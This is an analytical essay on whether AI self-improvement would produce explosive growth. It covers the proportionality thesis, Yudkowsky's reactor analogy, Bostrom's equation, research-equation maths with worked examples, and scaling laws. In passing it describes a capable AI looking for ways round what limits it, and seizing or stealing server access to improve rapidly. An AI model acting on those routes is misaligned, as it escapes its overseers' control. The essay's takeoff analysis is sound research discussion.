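# Modelling whether recursive self-improvement in AI would lead to explosive growth

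## What the returns curve is and what it is meant to decide

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems do the work of making better AI systems, which then do that work better. For some sixty years people have argued about how this would affect the pace of progress. Advances might come faster and faster, continue at roughly their present rate, or speed up briefly and then slow down. Much of the disagreement is about the returns curve, which is how much extra ability a system gains for each further unit of computing power, labour or money that goes into improving it. The curve is meant to determine what kind of takeoff to expect. A takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI research ability to ability far beyond it, and writers call it explosive when gains of orders of magnitude come within months or a few years.

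### Good's argument and the assumption inside it

The standard statement of the idea comes from the statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, he argued, such a machine could design better machines, and there would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind.

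*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) notes that many people have since questioned that "unquestionably". The early steps of the argument look fine, since a machine that beats humans at everything also beats them at designing machines. But the definition doesn't determine how much better the next machine would be. A machine could build a slightly better successor, and each later improvement could be smaller than the last, so that the machines approach a limit not far above the starting point.

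In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) calls the missing assumption the proportionality thesis, which says that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. If every generation is 10% more intelligent than its designer, the 49th generation passes 100 times the starting level. Chalmers also gives an example of how the thesis might fail, in which the gains are 10%, 5%, 2.5% and keep halving. Intelligence then never rises more than about 21% above the starting level, however many generations follow.

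Chalmers supports the proportionality thesis with an example from humans. He suggests that the gap in design ability between Turing and an average person is fairly small, yet Turing designs a computer and the average person designs nothing of importance. This is an intuition about a few remarkable people, with no measurement of either gap. *The Singularity: A Reply* reports a parody that a teacher in the audience offered Chalmers at a discussion in Berkeley. Suppose we train a superteacher who is better at teaching than any existing teacher. Teaching teachers is a kind of teaching, so the superteacher trains still better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" follows. Few people would accept this. Chalmers answers that a teacher who is 10% better need not produce pupils who are 10% better, and that the brain's capacity may impose diminishing returns. A defender of Good can reply that AI design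 is different, but that reply depends on facts about AI design that the original argument does not contain. Chalmers thought the prospects for an explosion might depend largely on the proportionality thesis, and was mildly disappointed that none of his commentators had concentrated on it.

Chalmers himself also pointed out that if the thesis holds on one measure of intelligence, it almost certainly fails on some rescaled version of that measure. Machines that score 1, 2, 4 and 8 double the score at each step. On a logarithmic scale, the same machines score 0, 1, 2 and 3, and the proportional gains shrink. Anybody who asserts proportional returns therefore has to say what is growing and why that quantity matters.

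### The Chicago reactor

In a 2013 paper, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, restated the problem as one of "returns on cognitive reinvestment". More computing power, faster computers or better algorithms yield cognitive labour, which is used to build larger, faster or better-designed minds. The question is whether the return is large enough to keep the process going. He wanted each side to write down its curve so that historical evidence could be used to rule some of them out. Five years earlier, in the essay *Hard Takeoff*, he had doubted that any mathematics could predict the trajectory quantitatively, because real progress includes jumps, bottlenecks and windfalls that recursion would magnify. One reader objected that someone who cannot predict the trajectory is in no position to call a gradual one unlikely. The 2013 paper sets the narrower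 task of predicting whether returns are above or below the threshold needed to keep the process going.

Yudkowsky illustrates such a threshold with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team ran at the University of Chicago on 2 December 1942. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons, some of which split other atoms. The multiplication factor, k, is the average number of neutrons that each neutron produces in the next round. If k is below one, the reaction levels off; if it is above one, the reaction keeps growing. As the team drew out a neutron-absorbing rod six inches at a time, the neutron count rose after each pull and then levelled off. After a final pull of twelve inches, it kept climbing, doubling every two minutes until Fermi stopped the reaction 28 minutes later. Those fourteen doublings correspond to the 16,000-fold increase reported in *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*,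 a later retelling on the If Anyone Builds It website.

The factor that produced this climb was 1.0006, a figure that also appears in the American government's history of the project, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*. At 1.0006 a doubling takes about 1,155 rounds, and the time that takes depends on how long a round lasts. Most neutrons come out the moment an atom splits (physicists call these prompt neutrons), but about 0.6% come later, from fission products that take time to break down. With prompt neutrons alone, the factor was only 0.9946, so the reaction could not grow without the later neutrons, and the wait for them slowed its growth. Yudkowsky calculates that if the prompt neutrons alone had reached 1.0006, the count would have doubled every tenth of a second. That is about 1,200 times as fast as the pile's actual growth, with the same factor.

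The return per round and the length of a round both matter for the pile, and it is easy to mistake an argument about one for an argument about the other.

Yudkowsky disclaims any argument by analogy here, and he is right to. Fermi understood neutrons well enough to calculate beforehand the layer of bricks at which the pile would go critical. Nobody understands cognitive algorithms that well. Besides, uranium bricks do not try to push the control rod back out, whereas a capable AI agent might look for a way round whatever is limiting it. With k now standing loosely for the return on reinvested thinking, he describes three scenarios:

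- In the "fizzle", k is below one. Each round of self-improvement yields less than the one before, on the view that linear gains in performance cost exponentially more computing power, and life continues much as it did.
- In the "combustion", k is slightly above one. AI systems join a world economy that already reinvests its discoveries, no single system supplies more than a tiny share of the progress, and growth speeds up by degrees.
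- In the "explosion", prompt k is well above one. A system makes improvements that take effect quickly, such as rewriting its own code or getting hold of far more servers, and becomes vastly more capable before anyone has to build a new chip factory.

Combustion is gradual only compared with an explosion. Yudkowsky attributes roughly this view to the economist Robin Hanson, who has predicted that the world economy would take between a month and a year to double once AI does much of its work. Yudkowsky also admits that the three scenarios are points on a spectrum that combines several dimensions into one, which loses some distinctions. His explosion differs from his combustion in the strength of the loop, the delay around it, and whether one system or a whole economy does the improving, so the scheme has no name for a strong loop with slow rounds or a fast loop that many companies share.

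### Bostrom's equation, and two meanings of optimisation power

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, put the problem into a single equation in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. A reading-group guide to the relevant chapter, *Superintelligence 6*, gives it as:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort put into improving the system, whether by engineers or by the system itself. Recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. The equation is true by definition, so all the disagreement is about how the two quantities change. Bostrom expected effort to rise once AI reached human level, partly because success attracts money and partly because of what he called crossover, the point after which the system's own work drives most of its improvement. He thought recalcitrance would probably fall. On this basis he judged a takeoff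 of minutes to years likely, though he could not exclude one of decades or centuries.

Crossover is further off than it sounds for an ordinary organisation. *Superintelligence 6* gives the example of Google making internet searches 10% faster. If its staff spend 0.5% of their working hours on searches, they save 0.05% of their time, and the company's next improvement arrives about 1.0005 times as fast as it otherwise would. This feedback is real but too small to notice. It would matter only if the product helped with most of the staff's work.

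A commenter on the guide objects to the other half of Bostrom's case, his suggestion that a new human-level system could easily gain a great deal, for instance by reading the whole internet or moving to more hardware. The commenter argues that a developer would surely have used up such easy gains on the way to human level. This has held up well for reading, at least, since developers now train language models on a large part of the internet from the start.

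Yudkowsky uses "optimisation power" to mean a system's ability to steer outcomes into a small, highly preferred set of possibilities, whereas Bostrom uses it to mean the effort that goes into improving a system. Yudkowsky's essay *Measuring Optimization Power* quantifies this ability by ranking all the possible outcomes, counting those at least as good as the one the system achieved, and dividing by the total. Each halving of that fraction is worth one bit, so a system that exerts 20 bits can hit a target of about one in a million. Hiring a second team of equal skill doubles the effort, but the resulting system may gain one bit of steering ability, several, or hardly any. The returns curve describes how steering ability depends on effort, so a reader who confuses the two will think that question is already answered.

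### Measures that researchers can use

Yudkowsky concedes that bits of optimisation, which measure how small the target is, do not correspond very directly to most of what history records, and he recommends reasoning about quantities closer to what we can observe. Four of these quantities come up very often.

Effective compute is physical computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the software that runs on it. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) report that better algorithms cut the computation needed to train a model to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. For that task, the same chips therefore provide 700 times as much effective compute as they did in 2019, an increase of about 2.5-fold a year. The factor may well differ for larger models, or for abilities that people pay for.

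Elasticity is the percentage change in output caused by a 1% change in an input, with other inputs held fixed. If output grows as the square root of an input, the elasticity is 0.5. Increasing the input by 1% raises output by 0.5%, and doubling the input raises output by 41%.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, developed a measure called time horizon. A system's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a stated probability, usually 50%, where length is the time the task takes a skilled human. If a model succeeds at half of the programming tasks that take an experienced engineer two hours, and does worse on longer ones, its 50% time horizon is two hours. This holds even if the model needs only ten minutes, because the human's time is used to measure difficulty.

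The Epoch Capabilities Index, from Epoch AI, combines results on many benchmarks into one score. Suppose an older model was tested on arithmetic and coding, and a newer model on the same coding test and much harder mathematics. The shared coding test lets the index place both models on one scale, even though the arithmetic test is now too easy to tell strong models apart. The index has no natural zero, so "10% more capable" means little. It makes more sense to ask how much a one-point gain adds to research productivity.

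Cunningham and colleagues caution that both the time horizon and the index have flaws. Chalmers's worry about rescaling also applies here in practice, because a time horizon that keeps doubling and an index that rises in equal steps can describe the same succession of models.

### Automation, acceleration and total gain

People often conflate three questions: whether AI can do the research, whether progress then keeps accelerating, and how large the total gain is. Good goes from the first to the last in one sentence, where he says that machines able to design better machines would "unquestionably" lead to an intelligence explosion.

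Cunningham and colleagues define AI research as automatable when AI can, on its own and at equal cost, make improvements at least equivalent to those of human researchers. Meeting this definition does not mean that laboratories have handed over the work, since adoption may be slow and regulators may require people to stay involved.

Self-sustaining acceleration is growth whose rate keeps rising even though the inputs from outside the loop are held fixed. They are held fixed because a laboratory that doubles its stock of chips every year can show rapid progress with no feedback at all. Suppose the laboratory replaces 1,000 researchers with AI systems that do the work of 10,000. The pace of research jumps, but it then declines if ideas become harder to find faster than the improving AI can compensate. In that case, research is fully automated and faster than before, but it is not accelerating.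 Acceleration could also begin earlier, while humans still do part of the work, if each generation of AI tools raises their output by enough.

Progress can also accelerate without the machines that design computers becoming more intelligent. Chalmers calls this a speed explosion, as distinct from an intelligence explosion. Suppose computing speed doubles with every two years of design work, and the designers are programs running on the latest computers. The first doubling takes two years, the next takes one, then six months, then three, and the infinite series of doublings fits within four years.

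The total gain depends on where the limits lie, and even a strongly accelerating loop can hit one early. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of kernels, the low-level routines that carry out a model's arithmetic on the chips. If kernels already run at 50% of their maximum efficiency, AI can at most double it, however quickly it works. Cunningham and colleagues call such an episode a growth spurt. Slowing progress can still go a very long way if it starts fast and the limit is high. In their strict usage, an "intelligence explosion" means that capabilities reach infinity in finite time. Physics presumably rules that out, so the useful question is how many orders of magnitude capabilities can grow before they reach a limit.

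Another question is whether gains in an ability that can be used to improve itself, such as programming, would also improve other abilities, such as scientific judgement or political skill.

Whatever the shape of the returns curve, war, regulation or a decision to stop could prevent the process from running. Chalmers thought motivational obstacles were the most likely. Yudkowsky deliberately leaves all such obstacles out and asks how fast an agent could improve if it were trying as hard as possible. Otherwise, he argues, the discussion goes in circles. People say that the possibility of an explosion does not matter because regulators will prevent it, and then that failed regulation does not matter because an explosion is impossible.

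### Three assumptions about hardware

The answers also depend on whether a model assumes the loop's hardware is fixed, rented or manufactured.

With fixed hardware, AI systems can improve only the software, meaning training methods, code and how they use existing chips. Self-sustaining acceleration under this restriction is called a software intelligence explosion. Each round of improvement lasts as long as it takes to have an idea, train a model with it and test the result. Large training runs take time, but nobody has to build or ship new hardware.

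Better systems earn revenue or attract investors, and a project can use that money to rent time on other people's servers. This can be very quick for a small project, which is why Yudkowsky counts buying (or stealing) server access among the fast routes to an explosion. Renting does less for a company that already controls a large share of the world's chips, because it moves existing machines from one user to another without adding to the world's total.

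Manufactured hardware means designing better chips and building more factories to make them. A round here includes construction, equipment and supply chains, and a new chip factory takes years to build. Cunningham and colleagues expect the larger economic loops, in which better AI raises output and the output pays for more computing power, to be slower than the software loop, and they leave these loops out of their main calibration partly for that reason. But in their model, the route through output and computing power can sustain an acceleration in AI capabilities by itself if its elasticities are high enough, even if the algorithms stop improving.

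## Turning a returns curve into a growth path

To forecast growth from a returns curve, we also need to specify who does the research, because an improved AI system that takes over research changes how much of it happens next.

In 2008 Yudkowsky illustrated this with a bond. If an investor spends the interest every year, the gain is the same each year, and the total gain after time t is y = mt, where m is the yearly return. If the investor buys more bonds with the interest, the rate of gain is proportional to the amount already held:

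dy/dt = m × y

For a holding that starts at 1, the solution is exponential growth, y = e^(mt). Over fifty years, a bond worth 100 that pays 5% a year yields 250 in interest if the owner spends each payment, but the holding grows to about 1,150 if the owner reinvests the interest.

Yudkowsky thought an AI that rewrites its own algorithms would make a similar switch, but starting from growth that was already exponential. Chips had improved exponentially for decades while the human brains designing them stayed the same. He thought it would be very odd if progress stayed exponential once the improving computers were doing the research.

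The bond equation keeps m constant, so it can't show what shape the curve would take instead. A bond pays 5% however many its owner holds, but researchers who have already found the easy improvements may need much longer to find the next one.

### The research equation

Economists have a standard way to let the return change as progress accumulates. The economist Charles Jones published it in 1995 as part of a model of economic growth. Cunningham and colleagues apply it to AI, as does Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. The equation is:

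dA/dt = δ × R^λ × A^(1 − β)

Here A is software efficiency, R is the research input at a given moment, and dA/dt is the rate at which software improves. The constant δ only sets the units. The two exponents determine how strongly the rate of improvement depends on R and A.

λ (lambda) measures duplicated effort and lies between 0 and 1. At λ = 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. At λ = 0.6, doubling the researchers speeds up progress by only about 52%, and it takes ten times as many to make it four times as fast, because people who work at the same time partly repeat each other's work. "Nine women can't make a baby in a month" is how Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, put it. The penalty applies to having more researchers, and they do not apply it to having faster ones. In their calculation, 30 times as many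 researchers speed up software progress 2.8-fold, whereas making every researcher think 30 times as fast speeds it up 5.5-fold. (Both figures include a discount because researchers also need computing power for experiments.)

β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β were zero, a team of constant size could improve software by the same percentage every year for ever. At β = 0.75, each doubling of efficiency leaves the same team improving it about 40% more slowly in percentage terms. Tadepalli gives two examples of gains that AI developers have already used up. They removed duplicated text from training data, and they corrected the balance between the size of a model and the amount of data it learns from. Nobody can make the same discovery a second time.

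*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) argues for this equation partly on theoretical grounds. Researchers tend to find the easier ideas first, so steady progress takes more and more work. Each idea also tends to multiply efficiency by some factor, such as 1.1 or 2, instead of adding a fixed amount. Under these two assumptions, it is natural to expect every doubling of the total work to date to produce a certain number of doublings in efficiency.

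This pattern has precedents. For several decades, the costs of solar panels and transistors fell by a fairly steady percentage with each doubling of cumulative production. Economic growth also stayed roughly constant during the twentieth century while the number of researchers grew exponentially, which the Jones model predicts but which is hard to explain with many rival models. This evidence is mostly indirect, because it comes from production and whole economies rather than software research. Eth and Davidson acknowledge that a mistake in this formula could overturn their analysis.

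### Closing the loop

So far, R has been a quantity of human work that comes from outside the equation. Suppose AI now does all the research and the stock of chips stays fixed. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. R is then proportional to A, and we can write R = cA for some constant c. Substituting this into the research equation gives:

dA/dt = δ × c^λ × A^(1 + λ − β)

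Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, meaning the speed of improvement as a proportion of the current level:

growth rate = constant × A^(λ − β)

As software improves, its growth rate rises if λ is larger than β and falls if λ is smaller. If they are equal, the growth rate stays constant and software improves exponentially. The ratio r = λ/β expresses the same condition as a single number, with the threshold at one.

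Cunningham and colleagues reach the threshold by adding elasticities. A 1% rise in efficiency changes the speed of improvement by (1 − β)% directly, and by another λ% through the extra AI researchers. Growth accelerates when the two elasticities sum to more than one, which again requires λ to exceed β. They report that the direct elasticity alone is well below one in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, so steady progress has required ever more research effort.

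Each time efficiency doubles, the number of AI researchers also doubles. Keeping growth at the same rate then takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as before. For r = 0.8 that is about 2.4 times as much, so progress slows. For r = 1.2 it is about 1.8 times as much, so doubling the number of researchers is more than enough.

Eth and Davidson show the same threshold with a toy model in which AI systems write papers. At first, one system writes one paper a month, and two papers double efficiency, so after two months the chips can run two systems. In their fizzle example, the next doubling takes six papers, which two systems write in three months, and the one after that takes eighteen, which four systems write in four and a half months. In their explosion example, the second doubling takes three papers, which two systems write in a month and a half. Each later doubling takes three-quarters as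 long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into eight months. Ideas get harder to find in both examples, but because the workforce doubles each time, progress slows only if the number of papers needed for a doubling more than doubles.

The ratio r is useful because researchers can try to estimate it before AI takes over the research. It is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles, whoever does the research. If research input has grown by 10% a year for a long time and software efficiency by 12%, r is 1.2. But researchers can estimate only the ratio from data of this kind, and the same r could come from a high λ with a high β or from low values of both. Davidson and Houlden use 0.6 for λ and say they know of no good evidence about it.

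The step from R to cA also assumes that research work is interchangeable. Tadepalli objects that a large enough group of first-year computer science students would then do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. He finds this implausible. Running more copies of a system does not necessarily let it do tasks that it cannot do at all, and the simple equation leaves out such tasks. The equation therefore applies most naturally after full automation, when no research task requires a human.

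### What the formula means when it reaches infinity

If λ is larger than β and neither exponent ever changes, efficiency becomes infinite on a definite date. Let g be the growth rate at the start, and measure A in multiples of its starting value. The solution of the equation is then:

A = (1 − g × (λ − β) × t)^(−1/(λ − β))

With λ above β, the expression in the outer brackets shrinks as time passes, and A diverges when it reaches zero. That happens at:

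time to divergence = 1 / (g × (λ − β))

Davidson and Houlden derive a general rule that each doubling takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the last. If that fixed factor is below one, the doubling times have a finite sum, as in Chalmers's speed explosion.

Growth can accelerate without diverging in this way. If the growth rate rose by the same amount with each doubling of efficiency, progress would accelerate for ever but efficiency would always be finite. In Jones's equation, the growth rate instead rises by the same percentage with each doubling, which is enough to make efficiency diverge. Yudkowsky said in 2008 that he was not predicting literal infinity, and his argument doesn't depend on it.

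No real system could diverge. A fixed stock of chips performs a finite number of operations per second, and for any given task there is some program that needs the fewest. As software approaches that limit, r has to fall to zero, because further research then gains nothing. Davidson and Houlden model this by lowering r by a fixed amount with each doubling. Time is another obstacle, because just before the divergence date the formula requires researchers to complete each doubling, including the thinking, training and testing, within an hour, then within a minute. At least one of the assumptions must therefore have failed by the calculated divergence date, but we can't tell from the date which one fails or how far progress has got by then.

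### A worked example

This example uses λ = 0.6 and assumes that software efficiency is improving tenfold a year when the loop closes. That is faster than the 2.5-fold a year that Cunningham and colleagues report for matching GPT-2, but slower than the doubling every three months, or 16-fold a year, that Davidson and Houlden assume for a broader measure that includes new capabilities. A tenfold improvement in a year corresponds to a growth rate g of about 2.3, the natural logarithm of 10.

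For a second case, suppose automation makes research five times as fast on the day it arrives, before any feedback. The growth rate g is then about 11.5. At λ = 0.6, a fivefold speed-up requires about fifteen times the research input of the human staff, because some effort is duplicated. Davidson and Houlden consider initial speed-ups between 2-fold and 32-fold, so five is not extreme. The table shows the gain in software efficiency after one year in each case.

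| r | β | Length of each doubling, compared with the last | Gain after one year, no initial speed-up | Gain after one year, research five times faster at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.75 | 11% longer | 7 times | 800 times |
| 0.9 | 0.67 | 5% longer | 8.5 times | 5,100 times |
| 1.0 | 0.60 | the same | 10 times | 100,000 times |
| 1.1 | 0.55 | 4% shorter | 12 times | 75 million times |
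| 1.2 | 0.50 | 7% shorter | 14 times | diverges after about ten months |

Without the initial speed-up, it would be hard to tell from the first year's results which side of the threshold the loop was on. Measurements of software efficiency are so rough that a 7-fold gain and a 14-fold gain could both look like a normal year. At r = 1.2 the formula diverges, but only after more than four years.

With the speed-up, even the loop that is slowing down improves software 800-fold in a year. At r = 0.8, the growth rate would take about two years and four months to fall back to its original level of tenfold a year, and by then software would be roughly 46,000 times as efficient as at the start. So growth that fizzles out in the mathematical sense, with r below one, can still produce a gain of several orders of magnitude.

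A value of r above one doesn't guarantee a quick gain either. If software were improving by only 10% a year when the loop closed, r = 1.2 would lead to divergence after about 105 years. The divergence date depends on both the initial growth rate and the difference between the exponents, much as the speed of the reaction in the Chicago pile depended on both the length of a round and the multiplication factor.

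Eth and Davidson make a similar point about slowing growth with different numbers. They suppose that software is doubling every month when full automation arrives, and that r is 0.7. Ignoring duplicated effort, they find that each doubling takes 35% longer than the last. Software still improves about 30-fold in a little under a year. They guess that this is comparable to how much the best AI systems now improve in a year from software and hardware combined.

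The poorly known λ also affects the growth path, even when r stays the same. Davidson and Houlden multiply their 0.6 by 0.5, giving the loop an exponent of 0.3, because they assume that only half of software progress comes from thinking and the rest comes from computing power for experiments, which is fixed here. With the same fivefold speed-up, a loop with r = 0.8 now gains about 4,000-fold in the first year instead of 800-fold, and a loop with r = 1.2 takes about 21 months to diverge instead of ten. The lower exponent makes the growth rate rise or fall more slowly, so every path stays closer to the exponential one and the initial speed-up accounts for more of the first year's gain.

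### The keyhole argument

Yudkowsky argued that when a chain of improvements feeds back into itself, it should either peter out rapidly or shoot upwards. A gentle takeoff would need exactly the right law of diminishing returns, which he thought unlikely. He accused people who expected one of making up a law with irregularities in just the places needed to keep growth smooth as the system began improving itself and changed hardware.

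In the research equation, perfectly exponential growth requires λ to equal β. Eth and Davidson agree that r is very unlikely to be exactly one by chance, but they can imagine people holding it there. During the COVID pandemic, governments imposed restrictions when infections rose and lifted them when infections fell. If the public treated AI the same way, slowing it down when it seemed too fast and removing barriers when it seemed too slow, growth might hover around a constant rate. Governments could also deliberately aim for a constant rate.

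A takeoff can be gradual without being perfectly exponential, however, and we can use the equation to work out which values of r allow this. Suppose we call growth roughly steady if its rate changes by less than a factor of two while software improves a thousandfold. At λ = 0.6, any r between about 0.86 and 1.2 meets that test. Over a millionfold improvement, the range narrows to between 0.92 and 1.09. At λ = 0.3, the value Davidson and Houlden assume, the range for a thousandfold improvement is 0.75 to 1.5. They spread their estimate of r evenly on a logarithmic scale from 0.4 to 3.6, and nearly a third of that spread falls between 0.75 and 1.5. Their estimate involves a good deal of guesswork, so this fraction isn't a reliable probability of a steady takeoff, but it does suggest that a steady takeoff doesn't require an "exactly right" law.

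In this model, progress below the keyhole also doesn't have to peter out rapidly. With r = 0.8 again, the tenfold starting pace and no initial speed-up, growth slows over the decade, so there is no explosion. But after ten years software is about 21,000 times as efficient as at the start, and it is still improving by around 70% a year.

Even exponential growth can be fast or slow. One reader of the 2008 essay pointed out that m in the bond equation can take any value, and that no particular value separates a slow takeoff from a fast one. Under the same equation, a system doubles in ability every ten years at m = 0.07 and every five weeks at m = 7.

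In the comments, Yudkowsky gave a version of the argument that doesn't depend on the exponent. He said that only a narrow band of the speeds at which an AI might improve would look moderate to humans, much as only a narrow band of the temperatures in the universe suits human life. We should therefore expect an AI to improve either so slowly that it seems stuck or so fast that it seems to explode. Another reader answered that the AI does not start at a random speed, because humans do all the early work of improving it, perhaps for many years, and afterwards it still depends for a time on a human economy to build its parts.

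The research equation supports this reply about the starting point. Just after automation, the growth rate is the pace that human researchers had reached, multiplied by the speed-up from AI. This ties the starting pace to a human timescale, but the start can still be fast. If human researchers had reached tenfold growth a year and AI brings a fivefold speed-up, growth at r = 1 is 100,000-fold a year, which is still inside the keyhole if the keyhole is defined only by the exponent. Someone arguing for a gentle takeoff therefore has to defend a modest initial speed-up as well as an r that is not far above one.

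The exponents may also change along the way. Cunningham and colleagues do not assume that they are constant, and expect that bottlenecks could lower them. A loop might then accelerate for a while and stop accelerating. If r starts above one and falls smoothly to zero at the physical limits of software, it must pass through one. Growth is fastest at that point, so the crossing would not make the takeoff gentle. A loop that starts with r below one could in principle cross the threshold in the other direction, for instance if a new method made further discoveries easier.

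Many industries have needed growing research effort to keep up steady progress, which weakens Yudkowsky's complaint that diminishing returns are a made-up story. He had a better point when he asked why the easy gains should run out at or before the level of the human brain. Eth and Davidson similarly describe humans as simply the first species on Earth intelligent enough to do science, which gives no reason to expect the limit to be close to our level. A distant limit leaves room for a large total gain, but r may not be above one on the way there.

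A reader asked Yudkowsky how he could call a gradual path unlikely while doubting that mathematics could predict the path at all. He replied that these were different problems. Predicting exactly where an asteroid will go, for example, is much harder than estimating the size of the keyhole it would have to pass through to hit the Earth.

The distinction is reasonable, and the table above supports Yudkowsky's pessimism about exact prediction. With research five times faster at the start, moving r from 0.9 to 1.1 raises the first year's gain from about 5,000-fold to 75 million-fold. But estimating the keyhole's size also requires numbers. In this model, the size depends on λ and on how many orders of magnitude the improvement has to cover, and the chance of passing through also depends on which values of r are likely. Yudkowsky could have made his case without the exact curve by showing that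 r stays clearly above one over many orders of magnitude and that growth is already fast when the loop closes, but his 2008 essay contains no estimate of either.

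## Comparing the curve with deep-learning scaling laws

Deep-learning researchers have measured some returns curves directly, as scaling laws. These are formulas that predict a model's error from its size, training data and training computing power. Laboratories train many small models, fit a formula to the results, and use it to plan a large model before paying for it. At first sight, these formulas suggest a fizzle, because error falls very slowly as computing power grows.

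### How error falls with compute

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to every possible next token. Researchers measure its error with the loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next, averaged over a lot of text. At a loss of 2, the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 14%.

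In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan and colleagues fitted loss as a simple power of compute:

loss = (constant / compute)^0.05

On this formula, halving the loss takes about a million (2^20) times as much compute. Kaplan and colleagues also advised developers to spend most of any extra compute on larger models and relatively little on more text. This advice turned out to be wrong because, according to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), they had extrapolated from the early stages of training runs, which made large, briefly trained models look better than they were. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, learned from fewer than two tokens for each of its 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

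Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and fitted a formula with separate terms for size and data:

loss = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The 1.69 stands for the unpredictability of the text itself, which no model can remove. The other two terms make up the reducible loss, and they shrink as the model and its training data grow.

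We can work out from this how fast the reducible loss falls with compute. Training takes about 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, so on a fixed budget a larger model has to learn from less text. Call the two exponents a and b. At the best split, making the model 1% larger lowers the size term by exactly as much as the lost text raises the data term, which happens when a times the size term equals b times the data term. The two terms therefore stay in proportion as the budget grows. For that to happen, N has to grow as compute to the power b/(a + b) and D as compute to the power a/(a + b), which gives:

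reducible loss ∝ compute^(−ab/(a + b))

With a = 0.34 and b = 0.28, the exponent is about 0.15, and halving the reducible loss takes about 90 times the compute.

In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) later found a mistake in this fit. They recovered 240 of the data points from the positions and colours of the dots in a published graph, and refitted the formula. Their exponents are 0.348 and 0.366, with a floor of 1.82, so halving the reducible loss takes about 49 times the compute. The original team's fitting program had stopped before reaching the best fit, and rounding one exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28 made the predictions worse. The original paper contained a clue to the mistake, because its published formula implied about 70 training tokens per parameter, while the team's two other methods gave about 20, the ratio they used for their own 70-billion-parameter model,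 Chinchilla.

Under the corrected formula, Chinchilla has a loss of about 1.97, of which only 0.16 is reducible. Training an equally well-balanced model with 49 times the compute would lower the loss to about 1.90 and raise the typical probability the model assigns to the right token from 13.9% to 15.0%.

The exponent also depends on the text and on how developers cut it into tokens. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, measured 0.093 on small models, which would mean that halving the error takes about 1,700 times the compute. Extrapolation adds more uncertainty. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the Chinchilla formula predicts held-out models less accurately as the gap in compute widens. *Skaling* (2026) combines features of the Kaplan and Chinchilla formulas. On one test of distant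 extrapolation, its prediction error is about a sixth of the Chinchilla formula's, though on another the two are nearly equal. Error declines slowly with compute in all these studies, but the second decimal place of the exponent is unreliable.

### The fizzle argument

The argument behind Yudkowsky's fizzle scenario rests on the premise that linear gains in performance require exponentially more computing power, because the number of possibilities to search is exponentially large and people find the easy improvements early. An AI that puts work w into improving itself therefore gains only log(w). If it adds this gain to its work and tries again, it gets log(w + log(w)), then log(w + log(w + log(w))), and so on.

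This sequence converges quickly. With w = 1,000 and natural logarithms, the first result is 6.908 and the second is 6.915. The third exceeds the second by less than 0.00001.

In the scenario, engineers can build a machine as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann, but millions of them accomplish only logarithmically more than one does. Humans are cheaper, so few people buy the machines. Chip companies stop building new factories because faster chips achieve little more than old ones.

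Scaling laws give some support to the premise that the work required grows exponentially with performance. But the argument also needs a conversion rate between performance and work. Adding the AI's performance, log(w), to the work, w, equates one unit of performance with one unit of further work, and scaling laws don't justify that.

Suppose performance is logarithmic in compute, rising by one unit each time compute doubles. If each unit of performance also doubles the amount of research the system gets done, research output is proportional to compute. If each unit raises research output by only 20%, ten doublings of compute (about a thousandfold increase) raise it about sixfold.

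### The same progress in different units

The exchange rate is easy to overlook because people measure AI progress in several units. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the Epoch Capabilities Index rises by about 6.5 points each time training compute grows by a factor of e (about 2.7), or 15 points for each tenfold increase. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates that time horizon grows as effective compute to the power 0.454, so a tenfold increase in effective compute makes the time horizon 2.8 times as long.

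The table applies these two estimates and the corrected Hoffmann formula to the same increases in effective compute. It starts from Chinchilla's loss and an assumed time horizon of one hour. The three estimates come from different sets of models, so the rows are illustrative and don't describe any real series of systems.

| Effective compute | Loss | Epoch Capabilities Index | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
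| 1 | 1.97 | starting score | 1 hour |
| 10 times | 1.92 | +15 | 2.8 hours |
| 100 times | 1.89 | +30 | 8.1 hours |
| 1,000 times | 1.86 | +45 | 23 hours |

The same progress appears to be dying out when measured by the loss alone, is perfectly steady on the index, and accelerates when measured in hours, with each step nearly three times as large as the last.

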